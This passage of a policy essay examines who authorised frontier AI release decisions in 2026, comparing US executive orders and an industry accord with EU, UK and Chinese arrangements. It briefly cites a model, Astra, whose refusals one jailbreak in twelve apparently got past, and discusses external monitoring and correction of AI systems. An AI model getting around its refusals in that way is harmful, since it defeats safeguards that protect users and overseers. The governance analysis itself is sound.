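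| See the evidence | Partly. Developers publish safety reports, but the government's tests are classified | Partly. Developers publish some documents and send fuller reports to officials | Partly. A government institute publishes research, but needs developers' permission to test | Very little |
| Comment beforehand | On some federal policies, not on a release | On the rules, not on a release | On general policy, not on a release | On some draft rules, not on a release |
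| Representatives set the threshold | No | Only the amount of computing power that triggers extra duties | No | No, and voters have no competitive national elections |
| Someone the public can remove can stop a release | No official has a clear legal power to do so | Yes, indirectly | Voters can remove ministers, but ministers lack the power | Officials have the power, but voters cannot remove them |
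| Contest the decision afterwards | Through lawsuits and investigations, with no appeal against the release itself | Through complaints and courts, within limits | Through parliamentary questions, which cannot reverse a release | Very little |

### Washington's executive orders

In early May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that large technology companies would share unreleased models with the government for testing. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website, according to Gold and Holmes's *White House postpones executive order on AI* (2026). The White House was also drafting an executive order under which developers would voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. One version allowed for access up to 90 days before launch, while some companies wanted about 14 days. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying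 and code-breaking, would have run classified evaluations, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

President Trump postponed the AI order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, because he thought it could be a "blocker" for American companies competing with China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to the president beforehand. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk called this false and that Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been discussing the order with the White House, while the public learned about the draft from leaks.

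On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the order gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA would judge which models qualified.

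This is a capability threshold, but it only determines which models the government wants to examine. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence. A test result therefore cannot stop a release unless the developer agrees.

Some officials had compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. Görgen objects that the FDA cannot call off its approval process just because companies might find it inconvenient. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the FDA also holds public advisory meetings and publishes summaries of its decisions, so outsiders can see why it approved a device.

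Over the summer, officials circulated a different draft order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen the draft. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, describes the proposed organisation as a public-private body that would supervise model releases. The draft had stalled by 28 August, and the leading developers went on to plan their Standards Authority without it. A federal order might have given the Authority a public supervisor, just as the SEC supervises FINRA.

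### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI met Trump for lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check that these controls work. An independent board committee will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

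An outside audit is an improvement for a company that had none. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four promises requires the company to publish the results. The auditor also checks only whether controls are "operating as intended", which leaves the company to decide what they should achieve. Under this accord, an auditor could have confirmed that Astra's safeguards worked as OpenAI had designed them, without saying whether it was acceptable for one jailbreak in twelve to get past the model's refusals. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

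The text accommodates both sides of the industry's argument about common rules. It says that every company is responsible for its own technology, which is Zuckerberg's position, but also that the companies will meet to agree on standards. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but they set no date or condition for doing so.

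### The inquiry and the task force

Weeks before the accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an industry-wide inquiry into possible AI harms to consumers. Austin reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing and revealed the inquiry the next morning. Trump had threatened the companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. Austin suspects the administration will tolerate cooperation it likes but keep the option of using antitrust law against an agreement to slow development.

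That is plausible but unproven. One FTC official did say that the country must "absolutely" win the AI race, an odd priority for someone investigating harm to consumers. But Congress made consumer protection part of the FTC's job, and investigators often keep an inquiry confidential at first.

On 4 October Trump named the members of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Ferguson is also a member, so he is now investigating the companies while helping to manage the government's relations with them. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing giving the group a role in enforcing the accord. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing",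 according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as AI companies. This outreach could become a real chance to comment, especially if the group publishes the comments it receives and explains its response.

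Trump also signed an order on the day of the accord telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. That definition could determine which models a later rule covers. On 5 November the Justice Department created its own task force, which Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The task force deals with misuse of the technology, not with whether a developer should release a particular model.

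None of these steps needed a vote in Congress, but voters can hold Trump's party responsible for them. Voters gave Democrats control of both chambers five weeks after the accord. Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, expects the new majorities to open investigations that could embarrass companies close to Trump. His article is openly hostile to the president, but congressional committees can demand documents and question officials under oath. The public may therefore learn more about these meetings in 2027.

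### How Europe drafted its code

The EU gave outsiders many more chances to comment. The European Commission's AI Office began drafting the Code of Practice in September 2024, with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil-society groups and elsewhere. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They circulated three drafts for comment before the Commission published the final version in July 2025.

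Participants did not have equal access. The lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that leading developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less contact with the chairs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also reports criticism that the process favoured industry over civil society. Rights groups objected when the third draft made it optional to assess some risks, including discrimination. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed.

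Companies had the opposite complaint. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Objections from both sides show that developers did not simply write the code themselves, though they do not show that the drafters struck the right balance.

The participants' influence was also limited because the final code still lets each company choose how much risk to accept. The AI Act has a similar weakness in its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. European standards bodies turn words like "fairness" and "human oversight" into technical specifications, so engineers may settle questions where legislators agreed only on general wording.

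Europeans have an indirect way to remove the commissioners who can stop a release, because the Parliament they elect can dismiss the whole European Commission by a two-thirds vote. Individuals have a harder time contesting a release. The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that high-risk AI systems help make about them, but not of a developer's decision to release a general-purpose model.

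### Britain and China

British ministers set up the AI Security Institute without legislation and changed its mandate twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. They narrowed its work to security, leaving out bias and discrimination. The institute publishes evaluation reports and its testing software, and parliamentary committees can question its work. But if a developer refuses to let it test a model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. A bill would make testing compulsory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026.

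China's government has more power over releases and faces much less public control. Developers must pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public, so officials can keep a product off the market. The Cyberspace Administration of China sometimes consults the public, as in 2023, when it took comments on draft generative AI rules for a month and relaxed several requirements in the final version. However, those rules deal heavily with political content, so the power to block a chatbot is not evidence that officials have set a limit on catastrophic risk.

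*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a Chinese-led World Internet Conference report from November 2026, recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment. The public did not choose its contributors, though they are a fairly broad group of specialists, including staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, Chinese research institutes, and foreign universities and non-profits.

The report also assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Without such arrangements, people may never learn that something went wrong, and so be unable to contest the decision behind it.

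### Do voluntary commitments fail on legitimacy?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes the most systematic case that company safety policies lack democratic authority. It compares six arrangements, including the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six requirements from political theory.

Legitimacy again means democratic authorisation and public reasons that people could accept. Accountability requires an independent body that can obtain information, question the decision-maker and impose consequences. Corrigibility means someone outside can correct or halt an AI system, and non-domination means affected people can challenge and overturn decisions. The other two requirements are that decisions are made at the lowest level that works and that the arrangement survives if one part fails. The table shows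 four of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Voluntary company commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing |

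The company commitments lack legitimacy because nobody authorised them democratically. The developers define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. Publishing a secret sentencing algorithm would let any statistician check its method, but publishing more about the company commitments would not make them legitimate. When OpenAI published its reasons for releasing Astra, readers could see that the company had approved its own safeguards, but they had no say in whether it should have done so.

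The ratings are open to challenge because one person designed the framework and made all of them, and the paper presents its patterns as hypotheses for others to test. The corrigibility scores also look odd. They are meant to measure whether outsiders can correct or halt a system, yet companies score better than the British institute because they can correct their own models. The paper acknowledges that a reviewer could reasonably rate the companies as failing here as well.

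Some of the evidence is also out of date. The paper treats companies' own reports as the only form of accountability, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators permanent access. That could improve their accountability score if the evaluators can publish what they find. It would add little legitimacy, because the public does not choose the evaluators either.

The high score for the FDA suggests a regulator with legal powers can govern complicated technology in a way the public can follow. But most AI medical devices do one narrow job, and frontier models are much harder to test. The paper cannot show whether company commitments score badly because the models are so capable or because the arrangements are so weak.

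### Have technologists taken over the thresholds?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that developers and AI safety organisations have been "subverting democratic processes" by choosing risk thresholds themselves. They say this became possible because legislatures and other public bodies never agreed on how much harm from AI is acceptable.

Khlaaf and West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, the engineer who tried to infer acceptable risk from the dangers people already live with. In their account, Starr thought a technologist in a democracy should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it, and he saw experts in decision-making positions as a sign of autocracy. They say American public bodies kept control of safety thresholds even during the nuclear arms race, whereas AI developers now use a supposed race with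 China and speculative existential risks to justify lower standards.

Technologists have long proposed thresholds as well as measuring risks, which complicates this account. Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, the same figure that Britain's regulator uses today. But a nuclear limit could not bind anyone until a public body adopted it, whereas OpenAI could adopt its own. The account is still compatible with Dahl's complaint about expert control of nuclear strategy, because reactor safety and plans for nuclear war involved different institutions.

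Khlaaf and West mainly discuss military and national-security uses, in which an unreliable model might contribute to the deaths of soldiers or civilians. Their argument that fear of extreme risks leads to lower standards fits that setting better than it fits Astra, because OpenAI's fear of a Critical cyber model led it to add controls and pause some work. But Khlaaf and West's complaint about who chose the threshold applies to Astra just as well, because caution does not give a company democratic authority.

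### Evidence against the charge

The public has had more influence than the White House meetings suggest. Elected legislators in California, New York and the EU passed laws on frontier models, the US Senate refused to block state AI laws, and the FTC asked for public comment on its plan to override some of those laws. Developers also publish safety reports that contain unflattering results, as OpenAI did for Astra.

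These openings mean the system is not completely insulated, but people mostly used them to influence what companies must disclose. Nobody outside OpenAI could use them to reject the company's judgement that Astra's remaining risk was acceptable.

Consultation can also leave a decision unchanged. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied 22 documents about a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, and rules on police surveillance in Oakland. They argue that officials record comments that fit their forms, such as suggested improvements, and filter out demands not to use a system at all. In Detroit, a fully documented consultation changed nothing. A law on community control gave Oakland's residents more power, but campaigners immediately saw its exception for urgent circumstances as a way around it.

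These three cases were chosen to illustrate a theory, so they cannot show how often this happens, and none involved a frontier model. But they give a reason to ask what Clayton's task force will do if a religious group tells it that nobody should build a certain kind of model. The report could include that objection, or only the group's suggestions for building the model more safely.

### Exclusion, secrecy or inaction?

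Developers clearly had more access to officials than the public did. They discussed the May order with the White House and preferred a shorter testing period, and their executives signed the accord over lunch. In Europe, they had their own workshops with the people drafting the code. There is weaker evidence for the suspicion that officials deliberately excluded the public, since they may have consulted companies because they needed their cooperation. Even the reported calls to Trump in May had a limited effect, because he signed a nearly identical order 12 days later.

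A need for secrecy explains some of the gaps. If the NSA published its hacking tests, attackers might learn about unpatched flaws, and developers could train their models on the answers. Details of how to make a pathogen are also better kept private.

But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish the standard. For example, it could announce that a model needs extra safeguards if it breaks into more than one in ten hardened systems, without naming the systems. The need to keep tests secret also doesn't explain why the White House withheld its voluntary framework for testing models, unless that document contains sensitive technical details. Elected representatives on the congressional intelligence committees can examine even classified evidence in closed sessions. And there is no security reason to stop the public from debating how many expected deaths would be too many.

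Legislative inaction best explains why no public body has set that limit. Legislators who acted gave people published frameworks, incident reports or a regulator that can withdraw a model. Elsewhere, developers and the president made the decisions. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, but it had not become law by the start of July. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments, which were supposed to be temporary, could replace enforceable law for a decade.

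Inaction can be a choice, though. Trump has ruled out federal regulation, Leading the Future spent heavily against a legislator who wanted more of it, and New York's governor negotiated away the legislature's ban on unreasonably risky releases. The new Congress will provide a better test of this explanation. If it passes a law on frontier models that still leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, inaction will no longer be a sufficient explanation.
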